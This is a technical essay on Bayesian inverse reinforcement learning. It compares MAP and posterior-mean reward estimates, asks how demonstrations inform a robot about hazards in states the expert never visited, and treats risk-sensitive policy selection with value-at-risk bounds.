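Under a uniform prior the second term is constant, so the MAP estimate is whatever reward maximises f. Their theorem covers five methods. Maximum margin planning searches for a reward that separates the expert's policy from all others by a wide margin. MWAL is a game-theoretic method designed to improve on the expert, and policy matching fits the learned policy to the expert's action frequencies. The other two are maximum entropy IRL and Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories.

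| Method | Measure of fit, f | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and Russell, sampled trajectories | Expert's value minus the best possible value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning (simplified) | The same gap, or its square as a penalty | Gaussian |
| MWAL | Learned policy's result minus the expert's, on the worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between learned and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
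| Maximum entropy IRL | Log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories | Uniform |

Maximum margin planning adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards. A Gaussian prior with variance σ² contributes the same sum, multiplied by −1/(2σ²), to the log posterior. The two match when λ = 1/(βσ²), so choosing λ amounts to assuming how large the rewards are likely to be.

The theorem leaves out a divisor that Bayes' rule requires. A likelihood must sum to one over all possible demonstrations, so exp(βf) has to be divided by a term that in general varies with the reward, as Z does in the trajectory model. Maximum entropy IRL is unaffected, because its f is already the logarithm of a probability. The other four methods maximise a function that has the form of a posterior but may not be the posterior of any model of the expert.

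The theorem lets designers describe these methods in the same terms and swap one prior for another, but it doesn't show that the mode is a better estimate than the mean. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved a similar result, that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known policy is a MAP estimate with a Laplacian prior, and they still preferred the mean.

### Climbing to the peak

To find the MAP reward, Choi and Kim start from an initial reward and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. This requires knowing how the optimal values change when the reward changes. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, and the optimal value is the largest of these linear functions. The optimal value is therefore made of linear pieces and has a well-defined slope everywhere except at the creases where they meet.

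Each step of the search normally requires solving the MDP for the current reward and inverting a matrix. But rewards in the same optimality region share an optimal policy, so the program stores each policy it finds with the inequalities that define its region. If the next reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the program reuses the earlier results. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. However, the posterior can have several peaks, and the search may stop at a lower one.

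### Results on grids and a racetrack

Choi and Kim tested the method on 24×24 and 32×32 grids where 30% of moves fail and send the robot in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions and gave each region its own reward weight, drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. The learner received 10 trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal expert. The table shows the value loss, which is how much less the learned policy earns than the expert's under the true reward, averaged over 10 such data sets. In each row, the mean and the MAP estimate used the same likelihood and prior.

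| Grid | Weights | Prior | Loss, mean reward | Loss, MAP reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24×24 | 36 | Gaussian | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24×24 | 36 | Uniform | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24×24 | 144 | Gaussian | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 24×24 | 144 | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32×32 | 64 | Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32 | 64 | Uniform | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32×32 | 256 | Gaussian | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 32×32 | 256 | Uniform | 2.24 | 1.34 |

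The MAP reward has the lower loss in seven of the eight rows, often by a small margin. In the other row, its loss is more than four times as high. Choi and Kim give no error ranges for these figures, and at least one looks odd. With the Gaussian prior on the 24×24 grid, the mean reward's loss is four times as high with 36 weights as with 144, although fewer weights should be easier to learn.

They also measured the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, and write that MAP was "consistently better" on both measures. Their numbers don't support this for distance. The MAP weights are slightly closer to the true ones in all four Gaussian rows, but the mean is closer in all four uniform rows, for example 3.27 against 4.45 for MAP in the smallest problem. This probably matters little, because two rewards can be far apart and produce the same policy, or close together and produce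 different ones, as Choi and Kim later point out in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

A simplified car race gave a clearer result. One of the two simulated experts gave reaching the goal a weight of 1 and driving fast on the track a weight of 0.1. Both estimates gave speed too much weight, 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for MAP. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the car with the MAP reward in 25, and the car with the mean reward in 33. The car with the mean reward took longer because it spent more time driving fast around the track. The difference between the two learners was statistically significant. For the other expert, who preferred to drive slowly, both estimates recovered nearly the right weights.

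### The best policy on average

These results count against the mean reward as an estimate of the expert's reward, but a learner that marginalises can use the posterior in other ways. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept Choi and Kim's case against the mean but still keep an approximate posterior over rewards. Their system flags unusual behaviour in streams of data such as vehicle tracks. They want to know how confident the system is in each alarm so that it can pass doubtful cases to a person.

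Even the mean reward has a stronger justification than squared error, namely the theorem of Ramachandran and Amir about its optimal policy. In symbols, let w(s, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ by a robot that starts in s and follows policy π. These counts don't depend on the reward, so

E[V^π(s, R)] = Σ w(s, s′) R̄(s′) = V^π(s, R̄).

The optimal policy for the mean reward R̄ therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state. It also has the lowest expected loss, because the best achievable value under each reward does not depend on the policy the robot follows.

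The best policy under the posterior can be quite different from the best policy under the true reward. For example, in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) used 100 random 8×8 grids with five demonstrations of five steps each. They scaled returns so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The policy for the mean reward scored 75.4 under the true reward. Under the posterior, it scored 112.1 on average, while the truly optimal policy scored 64.0. (Scores can exceed 100 because some rewards in the posterior allow higher returns than the true one.) The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the truly optimal policy passes through states that, given the demonstrations, might have negative rewards.

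The robot in the five-state chain is in a similar position. It returns to s1 because that is the better choice given its probabilities. It contradicts the expert because, under its model, the expert may well have made a mistake. With β = 1, for example, an expert with the true rewards would choose a1 in s1 only 53% of the time, so seeing that choice once is very weak evidence.

A designer who thinks the expert never slips should say so in the likelihood. Every reward outside the optimality region then gets probability zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) treats this case, in which the observed actions cut away part of the prior with linear constraints. What remains is convex, meaning that any average of rewards in the set is also in the set, so the posterior mean can't contradict the expert. (This requires an observed action in every state. Otherwise the rewards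 that fit may form a set that isn't convex.)

In the chain, a uniform prior leaves a triangle of possible rewards (R(s1), R(s5)) with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.26, 1). The mean, at about (0.09, 0.67), leads to the expert's policy in every state. The MAP estimate isn't unique, because every reward inside the triangle is equally probable.

### A prior that starts at the answer

Choi and Kim stress that the posterior mean fails in the chain even though they set the prior mean to the true reward. But they also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Cutting the two Gaussian priors off at those bounds moves their means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54, because a variance of 1 makes the priors nearly flat across such a short interval.

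With rewards of 0.47 and 0.54, the best action from all five states is to return to s1. The demonstrations therefore had to change the best action in every state, and they did so in four. But the peak of the prior stays at 0.1 and 1 after the cut, so a robot using the most probable reward would have followed the expert's policy before seeing any demonstrations.

The uniform prior gives the mode no such advantage, but the mode still leads to the right policy. A choice of a1 becomes more probable as R(s5) rises and as R(s1) falls, so the mode is at the corner where R(s1) = 0 and R(s5) = 1. It would be at the same corner if the learner had seen only a single a1 from an expert who acts almost at random, so its location does not indicate how strong the evidence is.

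The grid results need a similar check, because MAP won all four Gaussian rows even though the learner had the true prior. If the learner's model of the expert had also been right, no method could have beaten the mean-reward policy on average over many rewards drawn from that prior. With only ten data sets, chance may explain some of MAP's lead, and the sampler may not have found the true mean. The model of the expert was also wrong, because a softmax with a fixed β assigns some probability to mistakes and the expert made none.

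The later paper by Choi and Kim suggests that this last point matters. When their program estimated β from the demonstrations, still using a MAP estimate, the estimated β was much higher than the default of 1, and the value loss fell significantly. In the same experiments, the MAP reward did better than the mean when both used β = 1, with the sampler stopped after 20,000 iterations. So MAP may well work better when the designer sets β too low, which would be useful in practice. Neither paper compares MAP and the mean with β set correctly for both.

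Results from video games are mixed. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned rewards for five Atari games from 12 demonstrations ranked from worse to better. They trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the most probable (MAP) reward. The mean-reward policy scored higher in three games, most clearly in Enduro, by 487.7 to 135.0. The MAP policy scored higher in the other two, by 393.1 to 390.7 in Breakout and 5,870 to 5,505 in Beam Rider, but both gaps are small compared with the spread between runs.

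### The same world again

The chain, grid and racetrack experiments all evaluate a policy in the same environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how well either estimate would guide a robot in an environment that has changed.

Suppose a barrier cuts off s5 in the chain. An expert with the true rewards would now return to s1 and collect 0.1 at every step. With the uniform prior, the most probable reward gives 0 to s1 and to every other state the robot can still reach, so the robot has no reason to prefer any action. The mean reward gives s1 a positive value, so the robot returns there. It would be easy to construct a case with the opposite result. But Choi and Kim's test measures agreement with the expert in the original chain, so we can't use it to predict which estimate will do better after the change.

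### What still favours the MAP estimate

Computation time is probably the best reason to use a single most probable (MAP) reward. On the 24×24 grid, Choi and Kim found that sampling took much longer to converge than their gradient method, and that the gap grew with the number of weights. MAP estimation worked on problems with 576 and 1,024 weights, for which they report no results for the posterior mean. Their later paper applies MAP estimates to San Francisco taxi routes, on a network of 20,518 road segments. Standard Bayesian IRL is much slower for Atari games, where Brown and colleagues estimate that a single posterior sample would take more than 10 hours of training, so they use rankings instead.

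In favourable cases, finding the MAP reward is also a standard optimisation problem that reliable software can solve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* shows that, with a Gaussian prior and a fully observed optimal policy, the problem is a convex quadratic programme, so the search cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

A single reward is also easier to inspect. The MAP reward for the race car is five numbers, and someone who knows the driver could see that 0.29 is too much weight on speed. The mean also has five numbers, but the MAP reward is one of the learner's actual hypotheses, so the person can ask whether it explains what the driver did. No one could practically check thousands of sampled rewards this way, although a program can summarise them.

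When the demonstrations determine the reward well, the MAP and mean estimates nearly coincide, so the choice between them matters less. This seems to have been true of the slow driver on the racetrack. When the expert's behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous, both estimates still depend on the prior.

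## What demonstrations say about places the expert never visited

Before a robot sets off, its operator may want to know how likely the route is to cross a forbidden tile. A question to the learner about harm, like this one, is called a safety query. If the demonstrations cover every tile on the route, the answer is easy, because an expert who respects the constraints never enters a forbidden tile. Queries about places the expert never visited are harder.

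Demonstrations rarely contain direct evidence about places the expert never visited. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) explains that an expert can often demonstrate success at a task but not failure, because failing might wreck a vehicle. A learner that sees only successes has to infer hazards from where the expert did not go, but experts also avoid places for other reasons.

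Sometimes a place lies on a good route, but the expert goes another way. The red tile in the earlier example would have saved two steps, so the detour suggested that something was wrong with it. Other places, like the ten grey tiles, are on no plausible route, and the expert would not have visited them whether or not they were forbidden. Sometimes a kind of terrain is absent from the area where the expert gave demonstrations. For example, an expert who drives around a village in a dry month encounters no mud, so the demonstrations don't show whether the expert would avoid it.

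### How much an avoided tile reveals

The strength of this evidence is easy to calculate for a single tile. Suppose every move succeeds and the learner knows the reward and the status of every other tile. The trajectory model gives each route ξ a weight exp(βR(ξ)), and Z is the sum of these weights over all routes open to the expert. If the tile is allowed, routes through it make up a share m of Z, and m is the probability that the expert crosses the tile on a given trip.

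If the tile is forbidden, the routes through it drop out, and the total weight falls from Z to (1 − m)Z. A route that avoids the tile therefore has probability exp(βR(ξ))/Z if the tile is allowed, and exp(βR(ξ))/((1 − m)Z) if it is forbidden. The second number is 1/(1 − m) times the first. By Bayes' rule, N independent trips that all avoid the tile multiply the odds by this factor N times:

P(forbidden | D) / P(allowed | D) = [P(forbidden) / P(allowed)] × (1/(1 − m))^N.

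The reward of the route the expert took cancels out, so it doesn't matter which way the expert went round. (1 − m)^N is the chance that an expert who was free to cross would never have done so in N trips. The smaller this chance is, the more strongly the absence of crossings suggests that the expert was not free to cross.

The table shows the result for a tile with a prior probability of 0.2 of being forbidden.

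| Chance m of crossing, if allowed | Probability forbidden after 10 trips | Trips needed to reach 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 276 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 2,772 |
| 0 | 0.20 | never |

When m is near zero, the posterior stays close to the prior. A point estimate gives a definite answer despite this ignorance, and the answer depends on the method. For the tile with m = 0.01, the MAP estimate is still "allowed" after ten trips and changes to "forbidden" only at the 138th. Maximum likelihood gives "forbidden" after a single trip, because the likelihood ratio 1/(1 − m) is greater than 1 for any m above zero.

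The value of m depends on how much longer or shorter the route through the tile is, and on how good the expert is. A very good expert's trips are strong evidence about the shortcuts the expert declines, but almost no evidence about anywhere else. Suppose the route through the tile is one step longer than the only alternative. An expert with β = 1 would take it 27% of the time if it were allowed, so ten trips without a crossing raise the probability that the tile is forbidden from 0.2 to 0.85. An expert with β = 5 would take it less than 1% of the time, so the same ten trips raise the probability only to 0.21. If the route through the tile is instead one step shorter, a single detour raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.97 with β = 5, and to 0.48 with β = 1.

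Varied trips therefore help more than repeated ones. The tile's m depends on where the trip starts and ends, and the factors from different trips multiply. One detour around a tile that would have saved two steps (m = 0.88, as for the red tile) is as much evidence as about 210 trips with m = 0.01. An expert who wants to warn the robot about a tile could deliberately start from a point where the tile lies on the best route, then go round it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of teaching and treats demonstrations as communicative acts that signal the reward function. A learner with such a teacher would need a different likelihood, because the formula above assumes that the expert is only doing the task.

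### Shortcuts that a perfect expert declines

When an expert always takes the best permitted route, all the evidence about hazards comes from the better routes the expert declined. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use this evidence in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assuming that the learner knows how the expert scores every route. Any route that scores better than the demonstrated one must then break an unknown constraint, or the expert would have taken it. At least one cell on that route must therefore be forbidden, while every cell on the demonstrated route is safe. A solver then looks for a set of forbidden cells that fits both kinds of evidence.

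On a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are about 33.5 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations show that the cells they visit are allowed, which leaves 256 sets. Each route better than the expert's must contain at least one forbidden cell, and this reduces the number to three. Two cells are still in doubt, and because the evidence shows only that at least one cell on a route is forbidden, the three sets must be those in which only the first is forbidden, only the second is, or both are. No further task can separate these sets, because no route better than the expert's passes through only one of the two cells.

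This small remainder shows how a single set can mislead. To guarantee that no safe cell is marked as forbidden, Chou and colleagues can keep only the cells that are forbidden in every consistent set. Neither of the two doubtful cells qualifies, so a robot that relied on this list could drive through both, although that route is certain to be unsafe. If we treat the three sets as equally likely, each cell is forbidden with probability 2/3, and the route through both is unsafe with probability 1.

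Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what a learner can establish from any number of such demonstrations. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the learner can prove states unsafe only within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. Any route that goes deeper also passes through this outer shell, so the route could be unsafe because of the shell alone. Even parts of the shell may remain unknown. For example, if the expert is minimizing path length and drives in a straight line, there was no shorter route to reject, so the learner learns nothing from the trip about the ground on either side.

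To fill in the interior, Chou and colleagues can add a prior that favours some shapes over others, for example by penalising neighbouring cells that differ in status. In one simulation, this recovered a U-shaped region without error. But the prior then determines the status of the interior, and they note that this version no longer guarantees that every cell it marks as unsafe really is unsafe.

### Ten thousand safe trips

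A learner can also miss a hazard even when the demonstrations contain plenty of evidence. Zhou and Li use an 8×8 grid in which the robot starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right, with some unsafe cells in between. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Because of these slips, even the expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

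The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. It used apprenticeship learning, a form of IRL that looks for a reward under which the robot's average features match the expert's. The features were four smooth functions of the distance to the cells with the highest and lowest rewards. The learned reward was high at the goal but nearly the same in the unsafe cells as in the cells around them. A robot following the resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, more than three times the expert's chance.

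An expert with a 24.6% failure rate would practically never complete 10,000 safe trips in a row, so the demonstrations must be a selection of the successful ones. They are still evidence about the cells, because if the cells had been harmless, nobody would have had a reason to discard trips through them, and about a quarter of the recordings would have shown one. With m = 0.246, ten recordings without such a trip raise the probability that the cells are forbidden from a prior of 0.2 to 0.81. To use this evidence, a learner would need forbidden regions among its hypotheses and some idea of how the expert would behave without them. Apprenticeship learning has neither, and it keeps a single reward.

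Zhou and Li solve the problem by giving the learner an explicit safety rule that limits the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps. A program called a model checker calculates this probability for each candidate policy. If the probability is too high, the program returns examples of paths that lead to unsafe cells, and the learner searches for a policy far from them. With a limit of 20%, the final policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5% it had a 4.2% chance.

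The rule has to specify the unsafe cells, so a person supplies the knowledge that the learner failed to extract. Strict limits can also reduce performance. Zhou and Li repeated the experiment with a cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. After 2,000 safe demonstrations, ordinary apprenticeship learning balanced the pole for 165 steps on average, but had a 49.1% chance of breaking the safety rule. When that chance was limited to 5%, it fell to 0.04%, and the average fell to 83 steps. The safest policy let the pole drop after about 8 steps.

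### Terrain missing from the demonstrations

If a kind of terrain is absent from the demonstrations, reanalyzing them cannot reveal whether it is dangerous. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a robot that learns on grass, dirt and road and then encounters water. Maximum entropy IRL, which computes a maximum-likelihood estimate, adjusts each terrain's reward weight until the model crosses that terrain as often as the expert did. For water, both frequencies are zero from the start, so the weight stays at its initial value and the robot drives into the water.

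Their experiment tests the same idea with mud. A person steered a simulated Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot, through part of a 3-D village with grass and asphalt but no mud, and kept almost entirely to the asphalt. The robot then had to drive three routes in parts of the village with mud. Ellis and colleagues compared maximum entropy IRL with two versions of their own method, which computes a posterior over 64 reward functions, each giving grass, asphalt and mud a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. One version starts from a nearly uniform prior and the other from an informed prior that encodes a preference between terrains.

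The method reduces the posterior to one weight per terrain before the robot sets off. It measures the uncertainty about each weight on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete ignorance. If the uncertainty is at or above a threshold, the terrain gets the worst possible weight, −2. Otherwise, the terrain gets the posterior mean of its weight. The table gives the learned weights and the share of each trip that the robot spent in mud, averaged over five runs.

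| Learner | Grass weight | Mud weight | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | −0.304 | 0.000 | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Posterior, uniform prior | −0.258 | −0.687 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Posterior, informed prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The maximum-likelihood robot preferred mud to grass because mud's initial weight of zero was higher than the weight it had learned for grass. Both Bayesian versions spent less time in mud on every route. This made their trips over 60% longer on the second route (436 and 431 units, compared with 267), but path lengths were similar on the other two.

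The robot's avoidance of mud seems to owe much to the prior, although Ellis and colleagues attribute it to the high uncertainty about mud. Their rule for uncertain terrain had a threshold of 0.99, and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. The rule was therefore never triggered, and both versions used posterior means. The mean for mud, −0.687, is not far from −0.5, the average of the four weights that the designers allowed. A terrain without evidence gets a weight near the middle of the permitted range, which here happened to be low enough to keep the robot out of the mud on two routes. So the experiment compares one point estimate with another, better one. With a threshold of 0.95, the uniform version would have given −2 to both mud and grass, and the robot could not have distinguished unknown ground from ground that the person had mostly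 avoided.

The same gap appears when the data is a written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot while thinking only of grass, dirt and a target. The robot later meets lava. The learner treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, and assumes that she probably wrote one that leads to good behaviour on the training map. That map has no lava, so the written reward is equally probable whatever she thinks of lava, and the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. A robot that plans for the worst plausible weight then avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if gold had been missing from the training map.

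The robot can be cautious in this way only if it notices that the terrain is new. In one version of the test, a classifier trained on grass, dirt and the target labelled every tile as one of those three, and sometimes labelled lava as the target. Robots did much worse in this version, even with the full method. Ellis and colleagues likewise assume that the robot can recognise mud, and their simulation supplied perfect terrain labels.

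### Places the expert had no need to visit

An expert may also skip a place because they know something the robot doesn't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fruit pickers, who judge ripeness partly by touch. They therefore never demonstrate how to turn a fruit around and inspect it from all sides, which a robot with only a camera would need to do. The imitation gap is the paper's term for the difference between what the expert can observe and what the robot can.

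The main example has two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and one with a tiger (−100). The expert can see which is which and goes straight to the gold. The robot can't see this, but it can listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 1. If we ignore discounting and assume perfect hearing, a robot that listens first earns 9. A robot that copies the expert by opening a door at once has to choose at random and earns −45 on average.

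Here the odds formula would give a badly wrong answer if the learner assumed that the expert knows no more than the robot. Such an expert would nearly always listen first, so m would be close to 1. After a few demonstrations without any listening, the learner would be almost certain that listening is forbidden, when in fact the expert had no need to listen.

Vuorio and colleagues learn a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations, then add a separate prior over the reward in states where exploration is possible. The designer lists these states and gives each a reward of k times the highest reward, where k is uncertain. Only the average of k affects the policy. When it is close to 1, the robot expects almost as much reward from listening as from finding gold, so it listens many times before opening a door. At exactly 1, it never opens one. As the average falls, the robot listens less,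 until it opens a door at random.

Vuorio and colleagues point out that nobody could solve the problem without such a prior, because the demonstrations don't show which states are safe to explore. The prior need not be very accurate in this example. With perfect hearing, listening first is the better policy as long as the robot believes the penalty for listening is less than 55, and the true penalty is 1. In a larger maze, a range of middle values also led to about the right amount of exploration. But the designer must already know where the robot can explore safely, which they acknowledge could be a limiting assumption in harder problems. They suggest that in practice the designer might find safe states in recordings of other people or robots who behaved safely but not expertly.

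### Does a posterior that repeats the prior add anything?

On a large map, the designer doesn't know in advance which tiles the demonstrations will be informative about. A learner that computes the posterior can compare it with the prior tile by tile and show where nothing has changed. A person can then inspect those tiles, or keep the robot away from them, before an accident happens. For unseen mud alone, the designer could have skipped the inference and written down a number, because the posterior is the same as the prior.

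The posterior probability alone doesn't show how much evidence the trips gave about a tile. Suppose one tile starts with a 0.2 probability of being forbidden and has m = 0. Another starts at 0.01, and the expert avoids it on nine trips with m = 0.3. Both end up at 0.20. The first tile's probability is still its prior, and no further trip of this kind can change it. The second tile's reflects a good deal of evidence, and one more detour would raise it to 0.26. To tell the tiles apart, the learner has to store the prior or the value of m along with the posterior. The MAP estimate is "allowed" for both.

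An alternative that takes less computation is to ban everything the expert never visited. This assumes that every unvisited place is forbidden with probability 1, and after a few demonstrations it would rule out most of the map. It also treats a shortcut that the expert refused ten times the same as a corner that nobody had any reason to enter.

The objection is right that safety in unvisited places then depends on the prior, as it did on the errand over the grey tiles. Suppose crossing one unvisited tile saves 4 steps and the penalty for forbidden ground is 100 steps. The robot will cross if its designer sets the prior probability that the tile is forbidden at 0.03, but go round if the designer sets it at 0.05. If m is zero, no number of demonstrations will show which prior was right.

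For tiles the expert never visited, the posterior equals the prior only if the designer treats the tiles as independent. Suppose instead that an unknown share θ of all grey tiles is forbidden, with a prior density proportional to (1 − θ)^3 and a mean of 0.2. A nearly perfect expert takes a shortest route across fifteen grey tiles. All fifteen must be allowed, which multiplies the density by (1 − θ)^15, and the probability that any other grey tile is forbidden falls from 0.2 to 0.05. This is sensible if the grey tiles are all the same kind of ground. But if the designer assumed one shared θ for all kinds of terrain, seeing the expert cross grass, dirt and asphalt would make the robot more willing to drive into lava.

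### Where a prior about hazards could come from

Some recent work takes common knowledge about hazards from large models trained on text and images, and uses it as a prior. *Language as Cost* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, to identify potential dangers in what the robot sees. The system finds the risky objects in the image and turns them into a map of costs, without any previous experience of the hazards. The paper calls this map a prior, which the robot updates as it moves and detects new threats.

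Language models can also help a learner work out which parts of a demonstration matter. *Masked IRL* (2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction in words, and uses a language model to identify the parts of the state that are irrelevant to the instruction. Training then penalises rewards that depend on those parts. This removes some of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave, but a mistake by the language model could leave something important out of the reward.

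A prior from a general model can be wrong in both directions. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) criticises systems like *Language as Cost* for listing every danger that common sense suggests, which often makes a robot detour around objects that look dangerous but can't harm it. For example, a puddle that would stop a small delivery robot may be harmless to a Warthog.

The opposite error is to miss a danger. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests whether language models avoid dangers they haven't been told about. In one case, the model reads a description of a scene and has to work out that placing a knife on a table is unsafe if a child is near it. The paper finds the systematic risks named in its title. It adds that frontier models are now close to the top of the scale on planning ability, so awareness of danger is the main thing left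 to improve. The tests cover plans rather than probabilities, but a model that overlooks the child when it plans could also overlook the child when a designer asks it for a prior.

Such models can also provide a training signal. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trains a separate control policy using the output of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. The subtitle describes the result as "Safety Gains Without Anticipation". Anticipation is what matters for unvisited places, because the robot needs the warning before it arrives.

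A designer can partly check a prior borrowed from a vision-language model against the demonstrations. Suppose the expert's shortest routes pass through 40 places, and the model gives each a probability of 0.3 of being forbidden. If those probabilities are right on average, about 12 of the places should be forbidden, and a good expert should detour around them. If the expert detours around only two, the estimates are too high for this kind of ground, and the designer can lower them for similar places elsewhere. The designer can't check the estimates for mud this way if the village was dry during the demonstrations, and would need recordings from somewhere wetter.

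## Acting and asking questions under a posterior

A robot that keeps only one reward function can do little with it except look for the policy with the highest return. With a posterior, it can maximise its average return over all the plausible rewards, reject policies whose probability of harm is too high, choose the policy that does best in the worst cases, or ask the expert for help before it acts. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the posterior mean is enough for maximising the average, but the other options depend on how widely the posterior is spread.

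### Twenty sampled rewards

Suppose a program has drawn 20 equally probable reward functions from a posterior, and a robot must choose between two policies, a shortcut and a detour. The shortcut has a return of 10 under 18 of the reward functions and −50 under the other two, where the ground it crosses is dangerous. The detour has a return of 3 under all 20.

| Measure | Short cut (A) | Detour (B) |
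| --- | --- | --- |
| Return under any one of the 18 rewards | 10 | 3 |
| Mean return | 4 | 3 |
| Probability of a negative return | 0.10 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 90% level | 10 | 3 |
| Value at risk, 95% level | −50 | 3 |
| Average over the worst 10% (CVaR) | −50 | 3 |

If the MAP reward is one of the 18, a robot that relies on it compares a return of 10 with a return of 3 and takes the short cut, without accounting for any risk. The short cut also has the higher mean return, but only by 4 to 3. If someone sets a limit of 5% on the chance of a negative return, the robot has to take the detour, because the short cut's return is negative in two of the 20 samples, or 10%.

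The last three rows use measures of risk that are common in finance. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, define the value at risk (VaR) at level α as the highest return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α},

where X is the policy's return under a reward drawn from the posterior, and sup picks the largest x that qualifies. The short cut has a return of at least 10 with probability exactly 0.9, so its 90% value at risk is 10. It would still be 10 if the two bad returns were −50 million, because value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the chosen level are. At the 95% level it drops to −50.

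Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1 − α of cases. For a continuous distribution, we can calculate it by averaging all the returns at or below the value at risk. This doesn't work for a set of samples. The short cut's 90% value at risk is 10, all 20 of its returns are at or below 10, and their average is 4, which is just the mean. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that works for any distribution, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses it for the same reason:

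CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of (σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α)).

Here (σ − X)₊ is how far the return falls short of σ, or zero if it doesn't. With σ = 10, the two bad samples fall short by 60 each, which averages to 6 over all 20 samples. Dividing by 0.1 gives 60, and subtracting that from σ gives 10 − 60 = −50. No other σ gives a higher result. For the worst 20% of cases, the formula gives −20, the average of two returns of −50 and two of 10.

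### Bounding the loss of a policy

Twenty samples are too few for real use. Even if they are independent and only two give a bad return, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true probability of a bad return is below about 28%.

Brown and Niekum build this kind of sampling error into their bounds on how much worse a robot's policy might be than the best policy under the expert's true reward. For each sampled reward, they find the highest possible value and subtract the value of the robot's policy. They then sort these losses. A high loss is bad, so the 95% value at risk is now the loss that 95% of the posterior does not exceed. With N samples, their bound at 95% confidence is the kth smallest loss, where

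k = Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2, rounded up.

With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the formula selects the 1,916th smallest loss instead of the 1,900th. With 20 samples, it selects the 21st, which doesn't exist, so 20 samples are too few for a bound at this level. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but successive samples from a typical sampler are not.

The loss also needs a fixed scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the loss ten times as large. Brown and Niekum therefore scale the reward weights so that their absolute values add up to one.

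They tested the bounds on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight types of terrain, where 30% of moves went sideways. After one demonstration, the average bound based on the 95% value at risk was 0.94. An older bound, which compares how often the expert and the robot visit each terrain, was 142.59. After nine demonstrations, the figures were 0.13 and 47.53. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

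In these grids, the weights of two terrains can differ by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10 in total, so an upper bound of 47.53 is uninformative. The new bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of cases.

An advantage of the older bound is that it doesn't depend on a posterior. The accuracy of Brown and Niekum's bound depends on the learner's model of the expert. In another test, where the expert acted at random 20% of the time, their bound was often lower than the true loss when the learner assumed a nearly perfect expert (β = 50). It was highly accurate with β above 1 and up to 10.

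A driving simulation illustrates how such a bound could be useful. The learner received one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. It then had to rank three policies. The table compares the value-at-risk bound with a worst-case bound, which assumes the reward that would make the policy fall furthest short of the demonstration.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% value-at-risk bound |
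| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

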